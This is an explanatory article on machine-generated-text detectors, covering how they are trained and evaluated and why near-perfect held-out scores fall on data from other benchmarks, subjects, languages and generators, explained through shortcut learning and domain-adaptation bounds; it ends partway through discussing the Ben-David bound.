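# Near-perfect scores of machine-text detectors on their own data, and the case for validating on mixed data from elsewhere

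## What does a held-out score measure?

A machine-text detector is a classifier that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Schools want such tools to catch plagiarism, and online platforms want them to catch fake reviews and disinformation. Most detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Developers report how well a detector does on texts held back from its training, and the figure often exceeds 99% for a detector trained on a single dataset. That figure measures something narrower than skill at spotting machine text in general, because of how people build detectors and where the held-back texts come from.

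### How people build a detector

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors into two groups: trained models, and methods that rely on statistical signatures of machine text.

A trained or "fine-tuned" detector starts from a pretrained language model, which already encodes much about how words go together. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple method. It starts with RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million adjustable weights in its smaller version, and adds one linear layer that converts the model's internal representation of a text $x$ into a score $f(x)$, the estimated probability that a machine wrote it. The training texts are labelled 0 for human and 1 for machine. The loss is $-\log f(x)$ on a machine text and $-\log(1-f(x))$ on a human text, so a confident mistake increases the loss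 far more than an uncertain one. An optimiser adjusts all the weights to lower the average loss. Shen and colleagues make three passes, or epochs, over the training texts and cut each text off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Training a detector produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, from which developers choose one. For the detection competition reported in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) scored their baseline detector after every epoch on texts outside the training set and kept the best version. The last choice is the threshold, the score above which a text is labelled machine-written. Another competition, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, sets it at 0.5 and treats a score of exactly 0.5 as a refusal to answer. A user who is worried about false accusations can set it higher.

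A zero-shot detector skips the training on labelled examples. Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two off-the-shelf language models and changes neither. It starts from log-perplexity, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. Machine text tends to be predictable to a language model and so has low perplexity. But a prompt can spoil this. A paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist looks surprising whoever wrote it, if one does not know that somebody asked for exactly that. Binoculars therefore divides by a baseline, the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's own next-token predictions are to the other model at the same points in the text:

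$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901, and a paragraph about a capybara by GPT-4 scored 0.73. They chose the threshold using reference datasets, so even a zero-shot detector depends somewhat on labelled text. But it uses that text to set only one number, while fine-tuning RoBERTa sets 125 million parameters.

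### Training, validation and test texts

Developers usually divide a labelled dataset into three parts. They train the detector on the training texts, use the validation texts (also called development texts) to choose between checkpoints and settings, and compute the final score on the test texts. This keeps memorisation from inflating the score, since a detector that had only stored its training texts would do badly on the other parts.

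The default way to divide a dataset is to split it at random. Wang and colleagues merged three public collections of human and machine text, removed duplicates, and randomly assigned 70% of the remainder to training and 30% to development. One of the collections, MAGE, has texts from 27 generators (the language models that produced the machine texts) and 14 subject areas, and the random split put texts from all of them in both the English training set and the development set. A typical development text from MAGE shares its generator and source with hundreds of training texts, and often its prompt style and clean-up script too.

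In *Splytters*, which presents a software library for splitting data in other ways, Larson and Shah (2026) explain that a model can therefore score well by interpolating between training examples that closely resemble the test examples. On a toy two-dimensional dataset, their classifier reached 98% accuracy with a random split and between 59% and 91% with five splits designed to make the test data unlike the training data. Developers can remove some of the resemblance by hand. When Shen and colleagues trained on reviews of scientific papers, they kept all reviews of the same paper on one side of the split, but reviews from the same conferences and the same generators still appeared on both sides.

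Collecting new data can show how much the resemblance between training and held-out data inflates a model's score. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, did this for seven language tasks, none of them machine-text detection. They chose new samples that any user would expect a decent model to handle, such as headlines from the same outlets a year later. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. In the worst case, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model's error was about 80% lower than that of random guessing on the random split, but only 45% lower on the new samples. Even splits designed to be as hard as possible overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks, so splitting one dataset differently cannot fully replace getting another.

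### The metrics, on one table of results

PAN publishes a sample result for 3,589 texts. The scores match those of PAN's simplest trained baseline, a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts.

| | Verdict: human | Verdict: machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1,211 | 66 | 1,277 |
| Machine-generated | 27 | 2,285 | 2,312 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (1,211 + 2,285) / 3,589, or 97.4%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts called machine-generated, 66 / 1,277, or 5.2%. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of machine texts called machine-generated, 2,285 / 2,312, or 98.8%. Precision is the share of "machine" verdicts that are right, 2,285 / 2,351, or 97.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.980. The F1 for the human class is 0.963, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.972. The averaging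 matters when one class dominates. A detector that called all of these texts machine-generated would have an F1 of 0.78 but a macro F1 of only 0.39.

Several of these numbers depend on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. Suppose the same detector, with the same FPR and TPR, were used on a set in which one text in twenty was machine-written. Accuracy would fall only to 95%, but precision would fall to about 50%, so about half of the texts it flagged would be human-written.

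The other common metrics use the scores themselves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, which is convenient but doesn't quite match how detectors are used. The TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of machine texts that score above a threshold set so that only a chosen share of human texts, say 1%, exceeds it. Shen and colleagues report both metrics because in practice detectors run at a fixed threshold and flagging a human text is a serious error. Their detector trained on MAGE had an AUROC of 0.982 on MAGE's own test texts, but at 1% FPR it caught only 80% of the machine texts. Hans and colleagues use an FPR as low as 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand. PAN's sample is too small to measure a rate that low, since one mistake among its 1,277 human texts already gives an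 FPR of 0.08%.

TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%, can mislead because evaluators commonly set the threshold on the human texts in the test set they are scoring. A detector in use has a threshold set on earlier data, so its actual FPR on new kinds of human text may be far from 1%.

Last, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label. PAN reports one minus that value, so higher is better. In the sample the reported figure is 0.951, which makes the Brier score itself 0.049. The wrong verdicts, 2.6% of the total, can contribute at most 0.026, so at least 0.023 comes from correct verdicts with middling scores.

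### Source risk and target risk

All of these metrics are averages over some collection of texts, and the theory of classification has a way of making the collection explicit. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define the risk of a classifier as its expected loss under a probability distribution over inputs and labels. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate. Write $p_S$ for the source distribution, from which the training texts came, and $p_T$ for the target distribution, the texts on which somebody wants to use the detector. A detector $h$ then has two risks:

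$$R_S(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_S}[h(x)\neq y], \qquad R_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[h(x)\neq y]$$

The error rate on a held-out split is an average over draws from $p_S$, so it converges to $R_S$ as the number of held-out texts grows. The calculation does not involve $R_T$. Kouw and Loog make the same point about the usual error bounds in learning theory, which limit how far an empirical error can be from the true risk on the same distribution but do not bound its distance from the risk on a different distribution.

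Suppose a detector makes 2 errors on 3,600 held-out texts. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.2%. This is an excellent result, and it is sound evidence about $R_S$ if the 3,600 texts are independent draws. If they come in families of near-duplicates, the interval should be wider. But the result can't tell us whether the same detector's error rate on student essays from another country is 0.1% or 40%. The chance of seeing 2 errors in the held-out texts is the same in both cases, because none of those texts was such an essay.

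Getting from the held-out score to new text therefore takes a further premise about how source and target are related. Kouw and Loog give a bound that shows what such a premise would have to contain. With high probability,

$$e_T(\hat h_S) - e_T(h^*_T) \;\le\; e^*_{S,T} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p_S,p_T) + C$$

The left side is the target error of a classifier trained on source data, minus that of the best classifier for the target. On the right, $e^*_{S,T}$ is the lowest combined error a single classifier can reach on both distributions, $d$ measures how far apart the distributions are (as measured by the kind of classifier in use), and $C$ depends on the classifier's complexity. A held-out split contains only source data, so it can't be used to estimate $d$, which requires texts from the target, or $e^*_{S,T}$, which also requires labels for those texts.

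The premise may be true. A different distribution is not necessarily harder. Larson and Shah split a set of film-review sentences so that the test sentences were on average twice as long as the training sentences, and accuracy did not change. Scores on old and new data may also be correlated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. They found that models were less accurate on the new test sets, but that the relationship between old and new accuracy was almost linear. They had to build the new test sets to learn this, because they could not have worked out the slope from the old scores alone.

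D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on held-out data but sometimes very differently on tests of other conditions. The held-out score alone therefore gives no basis for choosing the model that would do better elsewhere.

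### Two senses of overfitting

"Overfitting" usually means fitting the training sample too closely. Kouw and Loog describe a model so flexible that it removes all error on the data it was given and becomes too specific for new samples. A held-out split is meant to reveal the resulting gap in accuracy, which for a detector might be 100% on the training texts and 80% on the held-out ones.

People can also overfit a held-out sample by repeatedly using it to choose checkpoints and settings, until the best score is partly due to luck. Recht and colleagues call the resulting inflation the adaptivity gap. They found little sign of it in the image models they tested, since the later models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from it, lost less accuracy on the new test sets than the earlier ones. Testing on new texts from the same source would reveal any such inflation in a detector's score.

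A detector can also overfit to a distribution, by relying on patterns that hold throughout the dataset, including the held-out part, but fail outside it. For example, if an export script left every machine text in a collection without blank lines, a detector could use that to classify all the held-out texts correctly. Training error and held-out error would both be near zero, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. A larger held-out split from the same collection would not reveal it either, because it would only measure the same error more precisely.

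Macko (2025) uses "overfitting" in this sense in *mdok of KInIT*, which describes a competition entry. He reads almost ideal validation scores as a sign of potential overfitting to in-distribution data. That would be odd under the word's usual meaning, because a high validation score is normally a good sign. Wang and colleagues likewise cite potential overfitting to explain why their English baseline had 96.2% accuracy on the development set but 74.9% on the final test set, which came from other collections.

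A drop of that kind does not by itself show that the detector is at fault, because the new texts may be harder for any detector. Recht and colleagues attributed the accuracy losses of the image models they tested to slightly harder pictures, and could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures. We can blame the detector only if we have some reason to think a better one was possible on the same target texts, which is the comparison on the left-hand side of the bound above.

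## How far do scores fall on text from elsewhere?

Shen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on each of four benchmarks (published datasets with fixed test sets) and ran every detector on every test set. This comparison can show whether a better detector was possible on the same new texts.

### From one benchmark to another

The IntelLabs benchmark contains reviews of machine-learning conference papers, including machine-written reviews from five generators. MAGE, in the version Shen and colleagues use, covers ten subject areas. FAID covers student theses and paper abstracts, with text from four families of generators. MIRAGE has five kinds of text and 17 generators, but its training set is only 500 human texts paired with 500 polished by GPT-3.5. The table gives each detector's TPR at 1% FPR, with its AUROC in brackets.

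| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.999 (1.000) | 0.034 (0.533) | 0.340 (0.785) | 0.262 (0.752) |
| MAGE | 0.529 (0.931) | 0.801 (0.982) | 0.038 (0.718) | 0.242 (0.787) |
| FAID | 0.832 (0.949) | 0.035 (0.551) | 0.924 (0.997) | 0.375 (0.828) |
| MIRAGE | 0.891 (0.995) | 0.119 (0.605) | 0.042 (0.920) | 0.784 (0.976) |

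All the scores in a column come from the same test texts. The detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of the machine-written peer reviews but only 3.4% of the machine texts in MAGE. Random scores would have caught 1%. The detector trained on MAGE caught 80.1% of the MAGE texts, so they can be detected. That detector used the larger version of RoBERTa, but size can't explain much of the gap, because the MIRAGE detector was just as large and caught 11.9%.

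How far scores fall depends on the text being tested as well as the training data. Peer reviews are relatively easy. The detectors trained on FAID and MIRAGE caught 83% and 89% of the machine-written reviews without having trained on any. MAGE is harder, and OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, which Shen and colleagues did not train further, had a higher AUROC on it (0.725) than any of the three new detectors from other benchmarks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the GPT-2-era generators in MAGE.

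AUROC can make a detector's performance on text from elsewhere look much better than it is. The MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID, but its TPR at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.042. No threshold could catch more than about 4% of the machine texts without wrongly flagging more than 1% of the human ones.

Shen and colleagues ran these tests with a single random seed, so small differences between cells mean little. They also trained detectors on three benchmarks pooled together and tested them on the fourth, after removing training texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. The pooled detectors had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61 on MAGE. On FAID the best of them reached 0.828, which is lower than the score from training on MIRAGE alone.

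The detector trained on MAGE did very well on one outside dataset, HC3, an early collection of questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT. Across HC3's five English subject areas, its average AUROC was 0.988 and its average TPR at 1% FPR was 0.896, higher than the 0.801 on MAGE's own test texts. Part of the reason may be that both collections include answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. But shared sources can't be the whole explanation, because the detector's TPR was higher on HC3's finance questions (0.972) than on its ELI5 questions (0.924). HC3 has a single generator and a single format, so it may simply be another easy dataset.

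### New subjects, same generators

Moving between benchmarks changes the subject, the generators and how the texts were collected at once. To change only the subject, Shen and colleagues kept the same set of generators, trained on nine of MAGE's ten subject areas and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each area. The average AUROC was 0.934 and the average TPR at 1% FPR was 0.588. The TPR ranged from 0.866 on arguments from a Reddit debating forum down to 0.274 on texts from XSum, a collection of BBC news.

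These averages are milder than most of the cross-benchmark results, but the scores behind them look alarming. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 test texts from the ten rounds, half human and half machine. The detector gave 99.4% of them a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and only 69% of those confident scores were right. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored at least 0.95, which means the detector was nearly certain that a machine wrote them. These were nearly all of the confident errors. The figures imply that at most about a hundred others were machine texts confidently scored as human. A detector is called saturated when it gives almost every text a score near 0 or 1, whether or not the score is right.

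A detector can misclassify 60% of human texts and still have an AUROC of 0.934, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If most of the misclassified human texts score 0.98 and most machine texts score 0.9999, the order is nearly perfect. The TPR of 0.588 assumes a threshold set on human texts from the new subject area, and that threshold would have to be extremely close to 1. A user who kept the usual threshold of 0.5 would get an FPR of at least 60%.

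In a separate MAGE test, the detector's ranking of texts also worsened much less than its classification of them. The test used four new datasets, including film reviews and medical questions, with machine texts from GPT-4. The AUROC was 0.969, barely below the 0.982 on MAGE's ordinary test texts, while the average of the recall on human texts and the recall on machine texts fell from 89.2% to 76.0%.

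Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, built their dataset so that they could vary text type, generator and prompt one at a time. They took 3,000 human texts of each type (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven generators write a counterpart to each text with six styles of prompt. They then trained a separate detector for every combination of text type, generator and prompt, starting from two pretrained models. All the detectors were nearly perfect on test texts from their own combination.

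Accuracy fell most when the type of text changed. Detectors trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news by the same generator, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news, so the loss depends on the type of text used for training. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, reports similarly uneven results when the generator stays fixed. Training on answers to questions transferred well there too, but training on film reviews often transferred worse, so "reviews" is evidently too broad a category to predict much about transfer.

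Changing the prompt usually reduced the accuracy of Xia and colleagues' detectors only slightly. The exception was a prompt that included three human texts as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors were trained on texts written with that prompt and tested on texts written with others, or the reverse. The generator and the subject stayed the same in these tests, so even a complete list of generators and subjects would not cover all the variation that affects a detector's accuracy.

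### Dozens of generators in the training data

The obvious response to these drops is to train on more varied text, and the organisers of GenAI Content Detection Task 1 already had such data. Their English training set of 610,767 texts included HC3, MAGE, which has 27 generators, and M4GT-Bench, which has 14. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on it as a baseline, and for the multilingual half of the competition they fine-tuned XLM-R, a similar model for many languages. They tested each baseline on the random development split and on two sets from other collections.

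| | Development (random split) | Second set | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: accuracy | 96.2% | 83.1% | 74.9% |
| English: macro F1 | 95.9% | 81.6% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual: accuracy | 95.2% | 84.7% | 74.7% |
| Multilingual: macro F1 | 94.8% | 65.5% | 74.2% |

The error rate on the English final test was more than six times that on the development split. The test included student essays, peer reviews and several other kinds of text, and much of the machine text came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. Varied training data may have helped, since the test score of 74.9% is well above the worst scores for detectors trained on one source and tested on another, but the development score was still not a good predictor of the test score.

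Part of the drop in English scores may come from a change in what counts as "machine-generated". In the second set, that label also covers some texts that people wrote and a model then polished. A detector that classifies such a text as human is wrong by the competition's labels, though many readers would find that answer reasonable.

The baseline was also not especially weak, since only 14 of the 36 teams that entered the English half beat it. The highest accuracy was 83.3%. The rules barred extra training data, so every team used the same data. Better models and training methods recovered at most 8.4 of the 21.3 percentage points between the baseline's development and test accuracies.

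### New languages

The multilingual training data covered nine languages. The second multilingual test set, MULTITuDE, is a 2023 collection in 11 languages, six of which (Catalan, Czech, Dutch, Portuguese, Spanish and Ukrainian) were absent from training. The accuracy of 84.7% on it is misleading, because about 89% of its texts are machine-generated and labelling every text as machine-generated would have scored higher. Macro F1 is more informative, since labelling every text that way would score only about 47%. Macro F1 on MULTITuDE was 65.5%, 29 points lower than on the development split.

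The final test was close to balanced, with 73,634 human and 77,791 machine texts in 15 languages. Eight of the languages were not in the training data, and six of these (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) were not in MULTITuDE either. Accuracy was 20.5 points lower than on the development split. The English baseline's accuracy fell by 21.3 points without any change of language.

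The competition's overall scores show only that multilingual training data did not prevent a drop of about the same size as in English. They don't isolate the effect of new languages, because the two baselines use different pretrained models and their test sets differ in sources and generators. The similar totals could hide a large drop from language and a smaller one from everything else. Measuring the effect of a new language would require testing a detector on the same generators and the same kinds of text in a language it was trained on and in one it wasn't.

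### New generators

*On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector on each of 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and tested it on the other 12. Each detector averaged about 95% accuracy on its own generator. None worked well on all 13, but detectors often worked well on a larger model from the same family. On news, for example, a detector trained on GPT-3 was only 3.6 points less accurate on GPT-4 than a detector trained on GPT-4 itself.

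Pu and colleagues then trained detectors on text from a mixture of generators, leaving some out. Leaving out GPT-4 and three other large models lowered accuracy only slightly, because smaller models from the same families remained in the mixture. Leaving out both GPT-3 and GPT-4 cut accuracy on GPT-4's news texts from 88.2% to 42.7%, below chance, although 11 generators remained. Leaving out both LLaMA models lowered accuracy on the larger one's texts by less than four points. The number of generators in the training data therefore mattered less than whether any of them resembled the one being tested.

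The generators of 2023 varied greatly in quality, which might have made transfer unusually hard. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used four OpenAI models released between March 2023 and April 2025, training RoBERTa on text from one model at a time and testing it on text from all four. The text covered scientific articles, news and stories. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over ten random seeds.

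| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The GPT-3.5 detector caught 97% of GPT-3.5's texts but only 22% of those from a model two years newer. In the other direction, the o4-mini detector caught 56% of GPT-3.5's texts. David concludes that newer detectors generally transfer better to older models than the reverse, but the Claude models don't fit this well. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, and one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's. The Claude figures are also less certain, because David had only about 800 human texts to go with each Claude model. Some of those may have been set aside for training, so a 1% threshold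 depends on fewer than eight texts.

Zero-shot detectors have the same problem. David ran Binoculars on the same models at the same 1% FPR. On academic text, it caught 62% of GPT-3.5's output and, after rounding, 0% of GPT-4o's, GPT-4.1's and o4-mini's. On stories, it caught 99% of GPT-3.5's output but only 27% to 40% of the output from the three newer models. Its AUROC on GPT-4o's academic texts was still 88%, another case where a detector ranked texts well on average but was useless at a strict threshold.

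Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared how different kinds of detector handle the same change in data. They trained the detectors on HC3, whose machine answers come from ChatGPT, and tested them on questions from ELI5 with answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. They first matched the human and machine answers for length. The detectors included RoBERTa, four similar pretrained models, a small neural network that looks for short word patterns, and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, which used more than 60 measures of style.

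| Trained on HC3 | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with style measures | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 99.3% | 72.5% |
| Small neural network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 96.8% | 79.7% |
| ELECTRA | 0.9972 | 0.960 | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.9968 | 0.958 | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| BERT | 0.9947 | 0.949 | 90.4% | 84.0% |
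| DeBERTa | 0.9913 | 0.876 | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The top three detectors are practically tied on HC3, but their AUROCs on ELI5 range from 0.830 to 0.974. The two most accurate on HC3 did worse on ELI5 than every pretrained model except DeBERTa. A near-perfect score on HC3 therefore didn't help in choosing among these detectors.

The detectors also made opposite errors on new text, with some falsely accusing human writers and others mainly missing machine texts. RoBERTa's average score for human texts rose from 0.06 on HC3 to 0.41 on ELI5, and DeBERTa's rose from 0.22 to 0.85, while both still scored machine texts close to 1. These are the false accusations that Shen and colleagues saw. XGBoost and the small network instead gave machine texts lower scores, with averages falling from about 0.99 to just over 0.5.

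Baidya and colleagues then tested the HC3 detectors on five more generators. With questions from HC3, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. With questions from ELI5, it fell as low as 0.858, and DeBERTa's fell to between 0.50 and 0.61. They conclude that the change of subject is the main obstacle. However, 69% of the HC3 questions they used also come from the ELI5 forum, so much of the subject matter is the same. The human answers were collected differently for the two datasets, and that may matter more than their subject.

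They also checked whether text further from ChatGPT's was harder to detect, measuring distance in DeBERTa's internal representations. If anything, closer text was harder to detect, and the two Qwen models, among the closest to ChatGPT, caused the largest drops in score. Five generators are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason for caution about substituting a general-purpose distance between texts for the distance in Kouw and Loog's bound, which depends on the kind of classifier.

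### Does the subject or the generator matter more?

FAID allows the most direct comparison, because its test sets change the subject and the generator separately. Shen and colleagues tested RoBERTa on labelling text as human, machine or mixed. Its accuracy was 93.7% on familiar subjects and generators, and 92.7% on familiar subjects with three new generators (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Accuracy was 72.7% when essays for the IELTS English test replaced academic writing and the generators stayed the same, and 67.7% when both changed. These figures are averages over three seeds, and results varied little between them. Further training on a small labelled set of the essays raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%, so the essays were not too hard in themselves.

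Xia and colleagues also found that scores fell more on new types of text than on text from new generators. The IntelLabs results are consistent with this. Two of the five generators in that test set were absent from training, and the detector still caught nearly every machine-written review.

But the generators in these comparisons are close in age. David's span two years, and the fall from 97% to 22% is comparable to most of the drops from a change of subject. The metrics differ, since small changes that barely affect accuracy can greatly lower TPR at 1% FPR. Even so, the safest reading is that a new subject lowers scores more than a new generator of about the same age does, and that new generators lower scores more as the training data gets older. The largest drops came from switching benchmarks, which changes the subject, the generators and the method of collection together.

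*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop. Its detector is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. It was trained on MAGE's ten subject areas and a second dataset, with text from eight generators. Its accuracy was 95.3% on its own test set, and between 91.0% and 93.7% on legal texts, emails and customer complaints rewritten by four generators not used in its training data. One of the four, Mercury-2, differs from most language models in that it does not produce text one token after another.

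This is good evidence that large drops are not inevitable, but accuracy doesn't show how often the detector mistakes human writing for machine text. On emails, accuracy was between 85.0% and 85.3% for all four generators. Each test used the same 150 human emails and changed only the machine versions, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests that most of the mistakes were on the human emails. If all of them were, the detector labeled about 30% of the human emails as machine-generated.

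## Why do detectors do well on their own data and fail on other data?

The explanation starts with how researchers build datasets. They usually take human texts from a few existing sources, write a prompt or two for each source, and have some generators write machine counterparts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, note that many collections rely on a single hand-written prompt, although people could phrase the same request in countless ways. Each of these choices leaves differences between the human and machine texts that a detector can use, even if they don't hold in other data.

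### How a dataset gives away its labels

Some of the differences between human and machine texts are in layout and grammar. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) measured these in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, using data from PAN's 2025 competition, where much of the human text is fiction. The human texts averaged 26 paragraphs and 14 grammatical mistakes, compared with 18 and 6 for the machine texts. In the English data of GenAI Content Detection Task 1, human texts averaged 5.3 mistakes and machine texts 4.5. Counting mistakes would therefore help a detector a lot on the PAN data but very little on the Task 1 data.

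Other differences are left over from the chat that produced the texts. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched for such traces in DetectRL, a benchmark with texts from four generators. They found that 94.7% of the texts by one generator, Claude-instant, opened with "Here is" or something similar. A detector could classify nearly all of that generator's texts from the first two words.

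The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by sampling from those that exist in the world. The "Here is" openings come from sampling, since anyone passing off a machine text as their own would delete them. Machine text may well contain fewer mistakes outside the dataset too, but a detector that relies on this will flag careful writers' work as machine-written. Cleaning a dataset can remove the openings, but it can't remove a real correlation, even one that is irrelevant to the task.

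Training lowers a detector's average loss, which any feature that separates the classes can do. According to the survey, models often learn the wrong feature because it may be simpler to learn than the relevant one or less noisy in the available data. A random split puts the same feature into the held-out texts, so the detector can score well on them without having learned the relevant one.

### Two detectors with the same perfect score

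As a toy example, suppose that all machine text shares some regularity in its wording (whether it does is an open question). Let $u$ be $+1$ for a text with one paragraph and $-1$ for a text with several. Let $v$ be $+1$ for a text with the regularity and $-1$ for a text without it. In the training data, every machine text has $u=v=+1$ and every human text has $u=v=-1$.

One detector looks only at $u$ and another only at $v$. Because $u$ and $v$ agree on every text in the dataset, both detectors give each text the same score. Their accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and any other metric computed from scores and labels are therefore identical. Now suppose that in another dataset, half of the human texts and half of the machine texts have a single paragraph. The wording detector is still always right, but the paragraph detector is right only half the time.

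Training usually gives some weight to both features. Suppose the score is $f=\sigma(3w_1u+w_2v)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and the factor 3 makes paragraphing three times as prominent as wording in the initial representation. Both weights start at zero, the classes are balanced, and gradient descent lowers the log loss. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the size of its input, so each step changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. Therefore $w_1=3w_2$ throughout training, and the sum inside $\sigma$ is $w_2(9u+v)$. When $w_2$ reaches 1, every machine text in the training data has a sum of 10 and a score of 0.99995.

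Suppose this detector is run on product reviews that all have a single paragraph. Machine reviews still have a sum of 10, while human reviews have a sum of $9-1=8$, which gives a score of 0.9997. Every human review is therefore scored as almost certainly machine-written, but every machine review still scores higher than every human one, so the AUROC is 1. Shen and colleagues' detector showed a milder version of this on new subjects, ranking texts well while giving most human ones a score near 1. A detector that puts most of its weight on a shortcut and a little on a sound feature would produce that combination.

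### Shortcuts and underspecification

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that work on held-out data from the same distribution but fail on data that differ from it systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-out pictures followed the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not show which rule the network had learned. When the objects appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance.

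The network was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which treats all positions alike, could not have taken this shortcut. The rule a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data. This may partly explain why detectors with nearly equal scores on HC3 performed so differently on ELI5. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because Geirhos and colleagues find that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

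D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can learn the wrong rule. In a structural conflict, the shortcut gives accuracy that legitimate features cannot, so the best model for the training distribution has to use it. They cite an image model for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which might rest on information missing from the picture. In underspecification, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but the training procedure does not distinguish between the two models and may return either. The toy example is a case of underspecification. Removing the shortcut lowers held-out accuracy somewhat in a structural conflict, but need not in underspecification.

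One way to look for underspecification is to retrain a detector with other random seeds. Underspecified training can produce models that fail differently, whereas a structural conflict should make identically trained models fail in the same way. Large variation between seeds would therefore be good evidence of underspecification, but small variation doesn't rule it out. The toy detector, for example, would fail the same way every time, because every run that starts with small weights gives paragraphs nine times the influence of wording, even though a perfect alternative exists. The FAID detectors of the last section lost about 21 points of accuracy on a new kind of essay, with little variation over three seeds, which suggests a structural conflict but could also be the result of underspecification.

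### The Ben-David bound

How bad can the error on new text be, given the error on the old? The standard answer is a bound named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, to which the inequality from Kouw and Loog is closely related. For any detector $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible detectors,

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S,p_T)+\lambda$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates on the source and target distributions, as before. The middle term compares how often two detectors disagree on source texts and on target texts, and takes the largest difference over all pairs in the class:

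$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S,p_T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{p_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{p_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error from the earlier inequality, which is the smallest value of $R_S(h')+R_T(h')$ over all $h'$ in the class. It is large when, for example, two datasets label polished human text differently.

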